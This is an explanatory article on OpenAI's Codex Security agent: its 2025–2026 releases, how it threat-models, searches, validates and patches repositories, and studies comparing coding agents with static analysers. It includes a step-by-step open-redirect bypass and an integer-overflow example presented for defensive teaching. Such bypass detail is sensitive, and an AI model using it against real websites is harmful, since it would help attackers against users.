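# Codex Security: OpenAI's AI agent for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities

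## What OpenAI launched in March 2026

Codex Security is an AI agent from OpenAI that looks for security flaws in software. A user connects it to a repository, which stores a project's code and the history of changes to it. The agent reads the code, searches for flaws that an attacker could use, tries to reproduce the ones it suspects, and proposes fixes. A person reviews each fix and decides whether to adopt it, since the agent does not alter the code by itself.

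OpenAI released Codex Security on 6 March 2026 as a research preview, which customers could use while the company was still testing and changing it. They used it through Codex web, the browser version of OpenAI's programming agent Codex, and it was free for the first month. In the launch announcement, OpenAI offered it to customers on the ChatGPT Pro, Enterprise, Business and Edu plans. OpenAI's later help pages also include Pro, but a note the company added to an older page at the time of the launch and Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026) both omit it.

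### Vulnerabilities and the cost of sorting them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. One example in OpenAI's announcement comes from GnuTLS, a library that other programs use to encrypt their connections. A tool in that library could write data one position past the end of a block of memory, a mistake that programmers call an off-by-one error. This can corrupt neighbouring data and crash the program, and some errors of this type let an attacker take control. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32990 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability its own identifier so that people can be sure they are referring to the same one. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, over 40,000 CVEs were reported in 2024 alone.

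Programmers introduce many flaws while making ordinary changes to a program, such as adding a login page or altering three lines of a payment function. Each change recorded in a repository is called a commit. In its own testing, OpenAI found that around 1.2% of commits introduced bugs, though not every bug is a security flaw. At that rate, a company that makes 1,000 commits a week would introduce bugs in about twelve of them.

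Security teams have long used automated tools to catch such mistakes. Static analysis checks code without running it, often by looking for known dangerous patterns. A static analyser might flag every use of strcpy, a C function that copies text without checking whether the text fits in its destination. Fuzzing runs the program on a very large number of generated inputs. A fuzzer might feed a million damaged image files to an image viewer and record which ones crash it.

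These tools can produce many reports, and some are wrong. The analyser in the example above would flag strcpy even if the previous line had already checked the length of the text. That report would be a false positive, meaning a finding that isn't a real vulnerability, but somebody would still have to read the code to discover this.

Triage, the sorting of security findings, is slow because a warning seldom contains enough information to show whether a flaw is real or how serious it is. An engineer has to work out whether an attacker can reach the suspect code, whether another check already blocks the attack, and how much damage a successful attack would do. If a scanner reported 500 findings and each took twenty minutes to check, one engineer would need about four working weeks to get through the list, before repairing anything. If most of the findings were false, most of that time would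 go to false alarms. Skipping part of the list is risky because the few serious flaws may be in the part that nobody read.

OpenAI presented Codex Security largely as an answer to this problem. In its launch announcement, the company argued that most AI security tools flag unimportant issues and false positives that people then have to sort, while AI agents write new code faster than security teams can review it. OpenAI also said that maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects and decide which changes go in, had told it that they already received plenty of vulnerability reports but too many were poor. OpenAI was selling a remedy for the problem it described, but its main competitor gave a similar account. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) describes too many vulnerabilities and too few people to deal with them.

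OpenAI's proposed remedy was to hand part of the sorting to a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and uses tools over many steps. If a programmer asks one to repair a failing test, for example, it opens the relevant files, changes a line, runs the test again, and tries something else if the test still fails. Codex is OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, and it passed five million weekly users in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI ‘open-sourced’ its AI security scanner. The scanner is still locked up* (2026).

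Because such an agent can run programs, it can test a suspected vulnerability as well as report it. It runs these tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can't reach other systems. If the agent suspects that a certain file will crash a program, it can open the file in a sandboxed copy of the program and observe the result without endangering the company's live servers. The ordinary Codex agent also works in a sandbox. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) explains how it runs commands on a programmer's own machine under limits on file and network access that the programmer controls.

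### From Aardvark to Codex Security

OpenAI first announced Codex Security on 30 October 2025 under the name Aardvark, about four months before renaming it. OpenAI called Aardvark, which ran on GPT-5, an "agentic security researcher". It had already spent several months working through OpenAI's own code and that of a few outside partners. With the announcement, OpenAI opened a private beta to which companies and open-source projects could apply. Participants were to work with OpenAI's team on the accuracy of the findings, how the agent confirmed them, and the form of its reports.

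Aardvark already had much of the design that OpenAI presented in March. The earlier agent studied a whole repository, examined commits as programmers made them, tried to trigger suspected flaws in a sandbox, and attached a proposed patch (code that repairs a flaw) for a person to review. It read code, wrote and ran tests, and used tools, roughly as a human researcher would. OpenAI stressed in October that Aardvark did not depend on fuzzing or on software composition analysis, which checks a program's third-party components against lists of known flaws.

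The March release was closer to a wider opening of an existing service than to a new technique. Aardvark had been a separate agent that used Codex to write patches, whereas OpenAI built Codex Security directly into Codex. OpenAI also extended access from selected partners to customers on several paid plans. It said that it had learned during the beta how to help users provide useful background about their projects, and that the findings had become less noisy over the same months. It did not name the model behind the new version, referring only to its "frontier models".

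As evidence that the agent worked, OpenAI cited two flaws it found during early use on OpenAI's own systems. One was a server-side request forgery (SSRF). Many websites fetch an address that a user supplies, for example to preview a link. If the server does not check the address, an attacker can enter that of an internal machine that outsiders cannot reach, and the server will make the request for them. The other was a cross-tenant authentication vulnerability, which OpenAI rated as critical. Cloud services often keep many customers, or tenants, on one shared system, and authentication establishes who a user is. A flaw that crosses tenants could let someone with an account at one company pass as a user at a second company and open the second company's files.

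OpenAI says its security team patched these flaws and many other issues within hours. Both flaws are serious types of error that depend on how the parts of a system trust one another, so a search for dangerous lines of code can easily miss them. But the announcement contains no technical details of either, so outsiders cannot judge how hard they were to find or whether an older tool would have caught them. OpenAI also quoted praise from NETGEAR, a maker of networking equipment that had joined the early access programme. NETGEAR called the findings clear and comprehensive but gave no numbers.

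### The first reactions

Anthropic announced a similar tool, Claude Code Security, on 20 February 2026, two weeks before OpenAI launched Codex Security. Both were released as research previews, with a person reviewing every suggested patch. Investors saw Anthropic's announcement as a threat to established security companies. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes sharp falls in cybersecurity firms' share prices after it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview* (2026) again raised the possibility that older firms would lose business.

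Ian Brelinsky, a member of the Codex Security team who had also contributed to Aardvark, told Axios that OpenAI released the agent because it wanted to be sure that it was "empowering defenders". Axios also reported that many security executives expected large companies to keep buying from several vendors rather than rely on one AI provider both to build their systems and to secure them.

A longer discussion followed on 13 March 2026, a week after the launch, in an episode of IBM's weekly podcast Mixture of Experts. The episode page, IBM's *AI code security*, includes a full transcript. Tim Hwang hosted three panellists: Ambhi Ganesan, who leads AI transformation work for the Americas; Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a principal research scientist; and Sandi Besen, an AI engineer. Codex Security was the first of four topics, and the segment lasted just under twelve minutes.

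Hwang asked why anyone needed a separate product when Codex could already do much of the same work. Besen answered that the software around a model matters as much as the model. Ganesan saw a commercial strategy of turning a general agent into products for particular trades, and expected AI agents to both create and find vulnerabilities. El Maghraoui hoped that testing in a sandbox would end false positives, but worried about the deep access to code the agent needs. People still disagree about the product mainly on these points.

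The discussion is more useful for its questions than as evidence, because the panel was reacting to OpenAI's announcement and none of the four described having used Codex Security. IBM attached a notice that the opinions were the participants' own and not necessarily the company's. IBM also has a commercial interest in the field. In June, its logo appeared among those of customers and partners in an OpenAI announcement about OpenAI's security programme.

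### Later releases in 2026

OpenAI added to the product and the programme around it through the spring and summer:

- 11 May: OpenAI introduced Daybreak, a cybersecurity programme that includes Codex Security, as a response to a rival Anthropic model, according to Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.
- 22 June: In OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the company announced an updated Codex Security plugin, an add-on for the Codex app, and Patch the Planet, a scheme that funds experts to help open-source projects.
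- Late July: OpenAI published the code of the Codex Security CLI, a version that developers run by typing commands, but kept scanning itself for approved customers, as The Next Web reported.
- 10 August: OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.
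- 3 September: In OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the company committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for water utilities, local governments and other defenders with small budgets.

By autumn, the name Codex Security covered three main forms: the hosted service launched in March (now called Codex Security Cloud), the plugin and the CLI. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* describes a related feature that checks pull requests, the changes programmers submit for approval before they join the main code. Another OpenAI guide for developers, *Building security review into your SDLC with Codex Security*, sets out four principles for making such checks a regular part of writing software.

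By 22 June, the hosted service had scanned more than 30 million commits in over 30,000 codebases, by OpenAI's count. OpenAI's *Codex Security* help page, updated in October 2026, still described the product as a research preview, open to the same four groups of customers as in March. OpenAI now charged for the hosted service by the token, the small unit of text that language models read and write, though existing customers had to opt in before paid use began. It advised new customers to start with a few repositories and a dedicated group of reviewers, because setting up the service and sharing its findings was "still relatively manual".

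## How Codex Security scans a repository and proposes fixes

Codex Security Cloud, the hosted service, takes each repository through the same sequence of steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | A GitHub repository | A temporary copy in an isolated container | The branch, the environment and how much history to scan |
| Threat model | The code | A short description of the system and its exposed points | Any of the text |
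| Search | Commits, the surrounding code and the threat model | Suspected flaws | The threat model that guides the search |
| Validation | A suspected flaw and, if possible, a running copy of the project | Evidence for or against the flaw | The environment in which the project runs |
| Ranking | Findings and the threat model | An ordered list | The severity of a finding |
| Patch | A finding and the code around it | A proposed change to the code | Whether to adopt the change |

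In a hypothetical example, a small company has a website where customers sign in to read their invoices. Invoice 1042 opens at an address ending in /invoices/1042, and the program first checks that the invoice belongs to the customer who asked for it. A programmer later adds a button for downloading invoices as PDFs. The new code checks that the visitor has signed in, but not who owns the invoice, so any customer can download somebody else's invoice by changing 1042 to 1043 in the download address.

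### Connecting the repository

The hosted service scans repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The user first connects the repository to Codex Cloud, which runs Codex on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security setup*, the user then chooses a branch (one line of development within the repository), an environment and a history window. The environment contains what Codex needs to run the project, such as the software to install. The history window determines how far back the first scan goes. A longer window gives the agent more context but makes the scan slower.

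The service makes a temporary copy of the repository in an isolated container, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Codex Security to help developers fix software vulnerabilities* (2026). A container is a sandbox with its own files and programs. The invoice company would pick its main branch, a time window going back more than a month, and an environment that can start the website with a test database.

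### Writing and editing the threat model

The agent reads its copy of the repository and writes a threat model, a plain-language description of what the system does, what it trusts and where attackers could get in. The model also covers sensitive data and trust boundaries, the points where information passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, such as when a customer's browser sends a request to the company's server. OpenAI chose to start with a threat model rather than a static analyser's list of warnings.

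For the invoice website, the agent might write that anyone on the internet can reach the sign-in page, that invoices contain names and bank details, and that customers should see only their own invoices. It has to infer all this from the code, which may not show whether the website is public or limited to an office network, but the team can correct the text.

OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* contains a short example for a different system. It describes a public API (an interface through which other programs send requests) for changing customer accounts. The API accepts structured text and uploaded files. One internal service checks who is making each request, and another records changes to billing. The example ends with a list of three areas for particular attention: the identity checks, the code that reads uploaded files, and the trust between the internal services.

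Suppose the owners of that API stop accepting uploads and start accepting payment notices from an outside firm. The next scan will still prioritize the code that reads uploads unless they update the threat model. Replacing the sentence about uploads with one about payment notices gives the agent a reason to check whether a stranger could forge a notice and mark an unpaid bill as paid. The edit also affects how the agent ranks its findings.

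OpenAI recommends editing the threat model first when findings miss the areas a team cares about or appear in unexpected places. Some users copy the text into an ordinary Codex session, improve it in conversation and paste it back. The threat model is guidance for a language model, so editing it has no fixed effect, unlike changing a setting that switches a check on or off. OpenAI's guide doesn't compare results before and after an edit, so it's hard to say how much a good threat model helps.

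A mistaken edit could make the results worse. If the invoice company wrote that only its own staff can sign in, the agent would have less reason to check whether one user could read another's invoices. Instead, the company adds that its accountants may open every invoice, a fact the agent had missed.

### Searching old and new commits

The first scan covers the repository's existing history, working backward from the newest commits through the chosen window. OpenAI tells users to expect this to take a few hours and not to report a fault if no findings have appeared yet. But SiliconANGLE reported that the initial study of the code could take up to several days, and *Codex Security Plugin* (2026), an independent guide that relays OpenAI's answers to common questions, also mentions initial scans lasting multiple days.

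Scans of new code are faster. When a programmer adds a commit, the agent compares the change with the whole repository and the threat model, a method OpenAI had already described for Aardvark. Looking at the change alone would often not be enough. The code behind the PDF button looks like any other download code, and the missing ownership check becomes obvious only when compared with the older invoice page, which has one. By autumn 2026, customers could choose between scanning the full repository and scanning commits.

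More detail about the search comes from the instructions that the Codex Security plugin gives to its model. OpenAI publishes them, and catalogues of such files reproduce them. The hosted service may use different instructions, but the two forms of the product share the same main steps. Under the version in Tessl's *finding-discovery*, the agent must record several facts about each suspected flaw:

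- the input that an attacker controls
- the missing check, or the dangerous operation that the input can reach
- the harm that could follow
- the nearest existing protection, and why it fails

For the PDF button, the input is the invoice number in the web address. The code doesn't check that the customer owns the invoice, so one customer can read another's bank details. The nearest protection is the sign-in check, which doesn't stop the attacker because they have a real customer account.

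The agent must also follow the code itself, because a commit's title and message may be incomplete or misleading. A message such as "Add PDF button" would not reveal the problem. If a separate feature for emailing invoices had the same omission, the agent should record it as a separate suspected flaw, because fixing the download would not necessarily fix the email. A remark that some code "needs more validation" does not count as a suspected flaw unless it identifies a route for an attack.

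### Validation and its limits

Codex Security validates a suspected flaw by testing it in a sandbox before the user sees it. In the launch announcement, OpenAI promised this only "where possible". It said that if the customer supplies an environment tailored to the project, the agent can try the attack on the running system. This can remove more false positives and produce a working proof of concept, a small demonstration that someone can trigger the flaw.

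With the invoice company's environment, the agent can start the website and create two customers in the test database. It signs in as the first customer and requests the second customer's PDF. If the website returns the file, the agent has reproduced the flaw. It should also request the first customer's own PDF to check that the website is working normally. Anyone on the team can repeat the test by following the recorded steps.

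Without a suitable environment, the agent may not be able to start the website. It can try to build the project in the container, according to *Codex Security Plugin*, but the build may need passwords or outside services that the container lacks. The agent then has to reason from the code. It follows the invoice number from the download address to the database and finds no ownership check on the way.

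That would be good evidence, but the conclusion could still be wrong. Some databases can block access to another customer's records. If the company had turned on this protection on its live server without recording it in the repository, the attack would fail even though the code looked vulnerable. The finding should include this uncertainty. Reproducing a flaw also leaves some uncertainty, because the test copy may lack a protection that the live website has, but it does show that the code misbehaves when it runs.

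The instructions in Tessl's *validation* list methods from stronger to weaker. For a flaw that might crash a program, the agent tries to build a special version of the program and make it crash, using tools that detect memory misuse if necessary. For other flaws, it can write a small test or send a hostile request through the real website or command line, as an attacker would. If running the program is impossible or would take too much effort for the flaw, the agent relies on reading the code.

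The same instructions require the agent to say what it tried and exactly what proof is missing, and it must not imply that validation took place when it did not. It must not treat a failed build as evidence that the flaw isn't real, and it should base its confidence on the evidence, not on how dangerous that type of flaw sounds. These rules show what OpenAI wants the agent to do, but a language model may not always follow its instructions.

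A later, shorter version in skills.sh's *validation* drops the ordered list of methods. The agent analyses the source code or attempts an authorised reproduction, depending on which would settle the doubt, and runs the program when this is feasible and proportionate. In the plugin, a finding can therefore pass validation even if the flaw was never triggered. OpenAI's help page defines validation more narrowly, as an attempt to reproduce the flaw. Readers would need to check which method the agent used to know what a passed validation means.

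On IBM's podcast, Kaoutar El Maghraoui hoped that testing in a sandbox would end false positives. Sandbox testing can help a lot with flaws that the agent can reproduce, but less with those that depend on unavailable services or on settings outside the repository. A real flaw can also fail the test, for example because the agent prepared the attack badly. SiliconANGLE reported that Codex Security keeps logs of the suspected flaws that failed, so that developers can check them for real ones.

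### Ranking findings by their likely effect

The hosted service uses the threat model to rank findings by their expected effect on the particular system. A flaw that exposes public product descriptions should rank below one that exposes bank details, even if the same programming mistake causes both.

The plugin does much of this work in a separate phase called attack-path analysis. Validation establishes whether the flaw is real, while this phase establishes whether a realistic attacker could reach it and what they would gain. Under skills.sh's *attack-path-analysis*, the agent identifies the attacker, their entry point, the input they control, the boundary they cross and the sensitive operation they reach. It also looks for the strongest evidence against the attack. The agent then judges impact and likelihood, and records a decision on every candidate, including any it ignores or postpones.

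In the invoice example, the attacker is any customer with an account. The invoice numbers run in order, so one customer could download thousands of files by counting upward. If the addresses contained long random codes instead, the missing check would be much harder to exploit and the finding should rank lower. The agent may also be less confident when it lacks information about how a company runs its software, but it should not discard a well-supported finding for that reason alone.

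The hosted service shows the results in two views. Recommended Findings is a changing list of the ten most critical issues in the repository. All Findings is a full table that users can sort and filter. Selecting an entry opens a page, which OpenAI lists as containing:

- a brief description of the issue
- the relevant commit and file names
- an explanation of the likely impact
- the relevant pieces of code
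- the route that data or function calls take through the program, when available
- the validation steps and their output

The page for the PDF flaw would identify last month's commit and show the download code, the invoice number's path from the web address to the database, and the test in which one customer received another's file. An engineer could use it to check the claim in a few minutes without rediscovering the problem.

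The plugin has a similar workspace, which OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin changelog* (2026) dates to June. It also shows a confidence level and, separately, how an attacker could reach the flaw. OpenAI's *Codex Security TypeScript SDK*, a guide for developers who build scans into their own programs, lists the root cause, validation and attack path fields as optional, so a company that feeds findings into its own software cannot assume that each one comes with proof.

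OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan* recommends that reviewers first confirm which version and part of the code the agent scanned, then check what it left out, and then examine the individual findings. It also recommends dismissing any finding whose evidence does not support the claimed attack route or impact.

### From a finding to an approved patch

The agent proposes a patch meant to remove the cause of the flaw without changing how the rest of the program works. SiliconANGLE reported that the patch comes with a plain-language explanation and that developers could, after reviewing it, send it to production, the live version of the software, by clicking a button. OpenAI's documentation instead says that the user can create a pull request from the finding page, which the team then reviews and merges under its normal rules. OpenAI also recommends running Codex Code Review, a separate feature,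 on these pull requests in case the patch breaks something.

A good patch for the PDF button would call the permission check that the older invoice page already uses, which lets accountants open every invoice. A more obvious patch would refuse the download unless the signed-in customer owns the invoice, which would stop the attack but also lock out the accountants. The better patch would also add three tests: a customer can download their own invoice, a customer cannot download anybody else's, and an accountant can download any customer's invoice.

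The plugin's repair instructions, in Tessl's *fix-finding*, address this danger. They rank closing the flaw completely first, preserving legitimate behaviour second, and keeping the patch small third. Before changing anything, the agent should start a second agent that can read the code but not edit it. The second agent independently traces the flaw and works out what must keep working, such as the accountants' access.

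Once the patch is ready, another read-only agent reviews it. The reviewer receives the finding and the proposed change, but not the reasons for the change or any claim that the tests passed. Withholding the explanation makes it harder for the reviewer to just accept the main agent's reasoning. The reviewer looks for remaining ways to attack the program and for ordinary uses that the patch has broken. The main agent confirms any problem the reviewer raises before revising the patch. The patch is reviewed this way only once.

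The agent finishes by reporting "fixed" if all the relevant checks pass, "no_change" if the code was already safe, or "blocked" if it lacks something it needs for a safe repair. For example, if nothing in the repository shows whether accountants should have access, the agent should report the question as unresolved rather than guess the company's policy.

In the plugin's workspace, users control the process with separate buttons. According to OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings*, the agent generates a patch without changing the user's working copy of the code. The user reads every changed line, applies the patch, and asks the agent to verify it. The agent then repeats the original attack, tries similar ones, and runs the relevant tests. Even if the check succeeds, a person must close the finding and give a reason.

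In the same guide, OpenAI describes a more automated process in which a single run scans a change, writes a patch for every finding and tests the patches without stopping for approval. This saves time, but a person may not see the work until the final code review, and must then judge the finding and the repair together. OpenAI recommends starting with one accepted finding at a time, so that a team can assess patch quality before it automates the process.

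### Corrections that affect later scans

A user can change the severity the agent assigned to a finding. OpenAI says the hosted service can use this correction to refine the threat model and make later scans more precise. Suppose the agent rated the PDF flaw as medium and the invoice company raised it to critical because of the bank details. The threat model might then describe invoices as highly sensitive, and the agent would have more reason to examine the next commit that touches them.

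A hasty correction can also affect more than one finding. A manager who lowers a rating to shorten the list of urgent work could lead the agent to treat the whole area as unimportant. OpenAI's announcement does not explain how a new rating changes the threat model, so it would be sensible to reread the threat model after changing several ratings.

The CLI documentation in Socket's *@openai/codex-security* describes a narrower way to correct false positives. A user marks a finding as false and gives a reason, for example that the page already checks permissions. Later scans dismiss a matching finding only if the same reason still holds. If a programmer later removes the permission check, the old correction should no longer suppress the warning.

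### Scans with the plugin and the CLI

The plugin and the CLI run scans on the user's own computer or a company's build server, and do not need a GitHub connection. The user can select a whole repository, a folder or a set of changes. A standard plugin scan has five phases:

1. In threat modelling, the agent identifies what needs protecting, where attackers could enter and which rules must always hold.
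2. In finding discovery, it searches the selected code for plausible flaws.
3. In validation, it tests or otherwise checks each one and records any missing proof.
4. In attack-path analysis, it judges whether attackers could reach the flaw, how much harm they could do and how severe it is.
5. In finalisation, it checks that the results are in the required form and writes the report.

A deep scan repeats the search with several agents, four at a time by default, to find flaws that a single pass might miss. In the CLI, this search can last up to 96 hours. The user can also set a time limit or a maximum cost, which may stop the scan before it finishes.

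A scan can stop early or leave difficult areas for later, so the results include a coverage record that lists what the agent reviewed, excluded or postponed, along with unanswered questions. An earlier version of the plugin's instructions, *Security Scan*, required the agent to account for every file in the selected area and give the exact reason for postponing a file or deciding that it did not apply. The current format labels overall coverage as complete, partial or unknown.

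An empty list of findings therefore does not show that code is safe. If the scan of the invoice website had postponed the folder containing the PDF code, it would have reported no flaw there because the agent had not examined it. The CLI also reports incomplete coverage as an error, so that an automated build does not treat an unfinished scan as successful.

A completed scan produces four main files:

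- report.md is the readable report for people.
- findings.json contains the findings in a form that other programs can process.
- coverage.json records what the agent reviewed and what it left out.
- scan-manifest.json records the target, the scope and the files that the scan produced.

Users can also export findings as a spreadsheet or in SARIF, a standard format that many security tools can read. OpenAI's *Export and track security findings* describes a separate plugin workflow that turns selected findings into tasks in systems such as GitHub and Jira. A person must approve the exact text and destination before the agent posts anything. A finding about the PDF button would include instructions for stealing invoices, so posting it publicly before the flaw is fixed would help attackers.

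The CLI can compare two scans and label each finding as new, persisting, reopened, resolved or unknown. It does not treat a missing finding as resolved if the later scan was incomplete or did not cover the same code. *Codex Security Plugin* warns that two scans of the same code may produce different findings, so a "resolved" label calls for some caution even after a complete scan. The invoice company would have better evidence of a repair if it repeated the original attack and the website blocked access to the second customer's PDF.

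## Whether an AI reviewer should start from static analysis

Many software companies already run a static analyser on their code. An AI agent could start from the analyser's warnings and separate real flaws from false alarms. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026), published on 16 March, ten days after the launch, explains why the company rejected that design for Codex Security. SAST, or static application security testing, is static analysis that looks for security flaws.

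### How static analysis follows data

Much static analysis traces data through a program. The analyser identifies sources, the places where outsiders can supply input, such as a form on a website. It then follows the input from one function to the next to see whether it reaches a sink, an operation that could do harm if an outsider controlled it. If it does, and nothing along the way cleans or checks the input, the analyser issues a warning.

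For example, a support page might take a server's name, add it after the word "ping", and run the result as a command to see whether the server responds. The form is the source and the command is the sink. If nothing checks the name, a visitor could type a second command after it, and the page would run both.

Analysers have to simplify, because following every possible value through millions of lines of code would take too long. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a small Java program that stores a visitor's text in a table under the name keyB and a harmless fixed text under keyA. The program then reads keyA and uses its value in a command. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used static analysers, both wrongly warn that a visitor could control the command. They track that outside data went into the table and that something came out, but not which entry it was.

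OpenAI accepts such simplifications as a normal tradeoff in scanning large codebases. It mainly argues that an analyser can trace the data correctly and still fail to determine whether the program's defences work. Suppose a program passes a visitor's comment through a function called sanitize_html before displaying it. The analyser can detect the function call, but it usually can't determine whether the cleaning is sufficient for the place where the comment will appear. A function that makes text safe in the body of a page may not make it safe inside a link.

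### A redirect that passes its check

OpenAI's main example is a website that receives an address, checks it against a rule for permitted addresses (an allowlist), decodes it, and sends the visitor there. Suppose a shop does this after customers sign in, to return them to the page they were reading, and wants to allow only its own pages. Its rule requires an address to start with one slash followed by any other character, so /basket passes. The rule has to reject two slashes because browsers read //other.example as the address of a different website.

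An attacker can get around the rule as follows:

1. The attacker supplies the address /%2Fother.example.
2. The rule finds a slash followed by a percent sign and accepts the address.
3. The program decodes the address. On the web, %2F is a code for a slash, so the result is //other.example.
4. The program redirects the visitor, whose browser leaves the shop and opens other.example.

This flaw is an open redirect. An attacker could use it to make a link to the real shop that redirects to a fake copy of its sign-in page. The rule works as its author intended, but the program decodes the address after the rule has approved it. If the program decoded the address first, the rule would find two slashes and reject it.

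A static analyser can list every step of this route without determining whether the check works. It misses the flaw if it is set to treat the check as effective, but if it is set to ignore the check, it flags safe redirects along with the flawed one. Someone could write a rule for programs that decode an address after checking it, but they would have to anticipate that mistake.

OpenAI illustrates the pattern with CVE-2024-29041, a vulnerability in Express, a framework for building web servers in JavaScript. Because of the way Express encoded redirect addresses, a malformed address could get past common allowlists and lead somewhere other than the address the website had checked. OpenAI does not credit Codex Security with finding the vulnerability.

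### How the agent tests a check

When Codex Security encounters a check, it is supposed to work out what the check should guarantee and then try to break that guarantee. One method is to copy a small piece of the program and write a fuzzer, which OpenAI calls a micro-fuzzer, for that piece alone. In the shop example, the piece would contain only the rule and the decoding step. The fuzzer could try thousands of short combinations of slashes, letters and percent codes, and report any result that begins with two slashes.

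This seems to conflict with OpenAI's help page, which says that Codex Security does not rely on fuzzing. The two statements are consistent if "rely" refers to how the product searches for flaws. Conventional fuzzing uses crashes to find unsuspected flaws, whereas in Codex Security the language model first identifies a possible flaw and may then write a small fuzzer to test for it. Readers of the help page could still wrongly conclude that the product never uses fuzzing.

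The agent can also use z3, a constraint solver, which looks for values that satisfy every condition in a set. Suppose a program has room for 100 bytes. It receives a message of *n* bytes, adds 10 for a header, and checks that the total is no more than 100. However, it stores the total in a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255 and returns to 0 after 255. If *n* is 250, the real total is 260, but the integer overflow leaves 4 in the byte, so the check passes and the program copies 250 bytes into a space for 100.

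The agent could use z3 to check whether any *n* from 0 to 255 makes the stored total at most 100 and the real total more than 100. z3 would return a value from 246 to 255, all of which meet both conditions. If no such value existed, z3 could prove it, whereas a fuzzer could only report that it hadn't found one. Either result could be wrong about the code if the agent described the code incorrectly.

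OpenAI considers a complete attack on the running program, which the agent attempts during validation where it can, to be the best proof.

### Whether a scanner's report narrows the search

OpenAI acknowledges that existing findings can help with narrow, familiar types of flaw, but gives three reasons for not starting a general search with them. One is that the agent may spend most of its effort where another tool has already looked, and miss types of flaw that the tool can't recognise. *vEcho* (2026) similarly argues that a language model given a scanner's output can verify what the scanner found but can't discover anything else.

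Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, provide the most relevant numbers. They compared four static analysers with two general coding agents, Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6), on 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types in C, C++ and Java projects. They turned off the agents' internet search. In a second test, they ran the tools on 24 current projects or parts of projects and estimated how many of the warnings were false. The table gives the results for both agents and two of the analysers.

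| Tool | Known flaws found, C/C++ | Known flaws found, Java | False warnings, C/C++ | False warnings, Java | Average model cost and time per current project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 of 110 | 99 of 155 | 9% | 32% | $5.38, 15 minutes |
| Claude Code | 65 of 110 | 127 of 155 | 74% | 82% | $9.67, 13 minutes |
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 | 22 of 155 | 86% | 77% | None, 21 minutes |
| Semgrep | 0 of 110 | 7 of 105 | 100% | 93% | None, under 1 minute |

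The scanners missed most of the known flaws, so an agent that examined only their warnings would have missed them too. CodeQL also produced 6,345 warnings on one project, the multimedia software GPAC. Most of them flagged a missing check for an empty result, which the programmers had left out because the functions never return one in the way GPAC uses them.

In IRIS, one of the specialised systems in the study, a scanner limits where the model looks. The language model identifies likely sources and sinks, CodeQL searches for routes between them, and the model judges the routes that CodeQL finds. Of the 105 Java flaws of the types IRIS supports, CodeQL alone found 17, IRIS with GPT-5.4 found 33, and Codex with the same model found 60. Adding the model to the scanner helped, but the model found more when it could search freely.

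But the study also contains evidence that program analysis can widen an agent's search. Both agents tended to miss flaws in long files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, they searched for functions that reserve memory but overlooked one specific to the project. When Li and colleagues supplied a list of the project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, Codex found 45 of 50 memory leaks, up from 34, and Claude Code found 48, up from 40. These lists were complete, and a real tool might produce worse ones. Even so, a scanner could help an agent by listing relevant functions without flagging any code as vulnerable.

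The study has several weaknesses. The researchers ran each AI system only once, and Codex's low rate of false warnings is based on only 44 warnings. Codex judged which warnings were true, including its own, although it was right in about 94% of the 621 cases that people checked. The researchers also tested the ordinary Codex agent, not Codex Security.

### Whether the agent inherits a scanner's mistakes

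OpenAI's next reason is that the agent may accept the judgements in a scanner's report without checking them. For instance, a scanner may treat a certain function as cleaning input properly, and the agent may then do the same.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested almost exactly this. They asked language models to judge each function in pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and supplied notes from an analysis tool along with the code. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that a necessary check was present or missing. The models could have refuted the false notes by reading the code. For example, one note described line 12 as making a check, but that line only returned an error value.

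False assurances were the most harmful, reducing the share of real vulnerabilities that the models detected by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, and sometimes improved it. Models told that a check was missing would often look for it and find it, but they tended to move on when told it was present. One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances, even though it could refute most of both when asked to check them separately.

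*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that eight models' verdicts on a piece of code changed when they were told an earlier analysis had judged it safe or vulnerable. Susceptibility, the paper's measure of the difference, averaged 23.5%.

So OpenAI's concern is justified, but it applies more to statements that code is safe than to warnings. A list of findings consists mainly of warnings, and the models in Liu and Gao's experiment usually checked those. An agent might also treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, although Liu and Gao did not test this.

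The results also suggest ways to use a scanner safely. When a separate step checked each note against the code and showed the model which notes were wrong, the DeepSeek model's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. The gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance. In a smaller exploratory test, true notes helped more when the model judged the code before reading them. These experiments used single functions and no OpenAI models, so the results may not hold for Codex Security in a whole repository.

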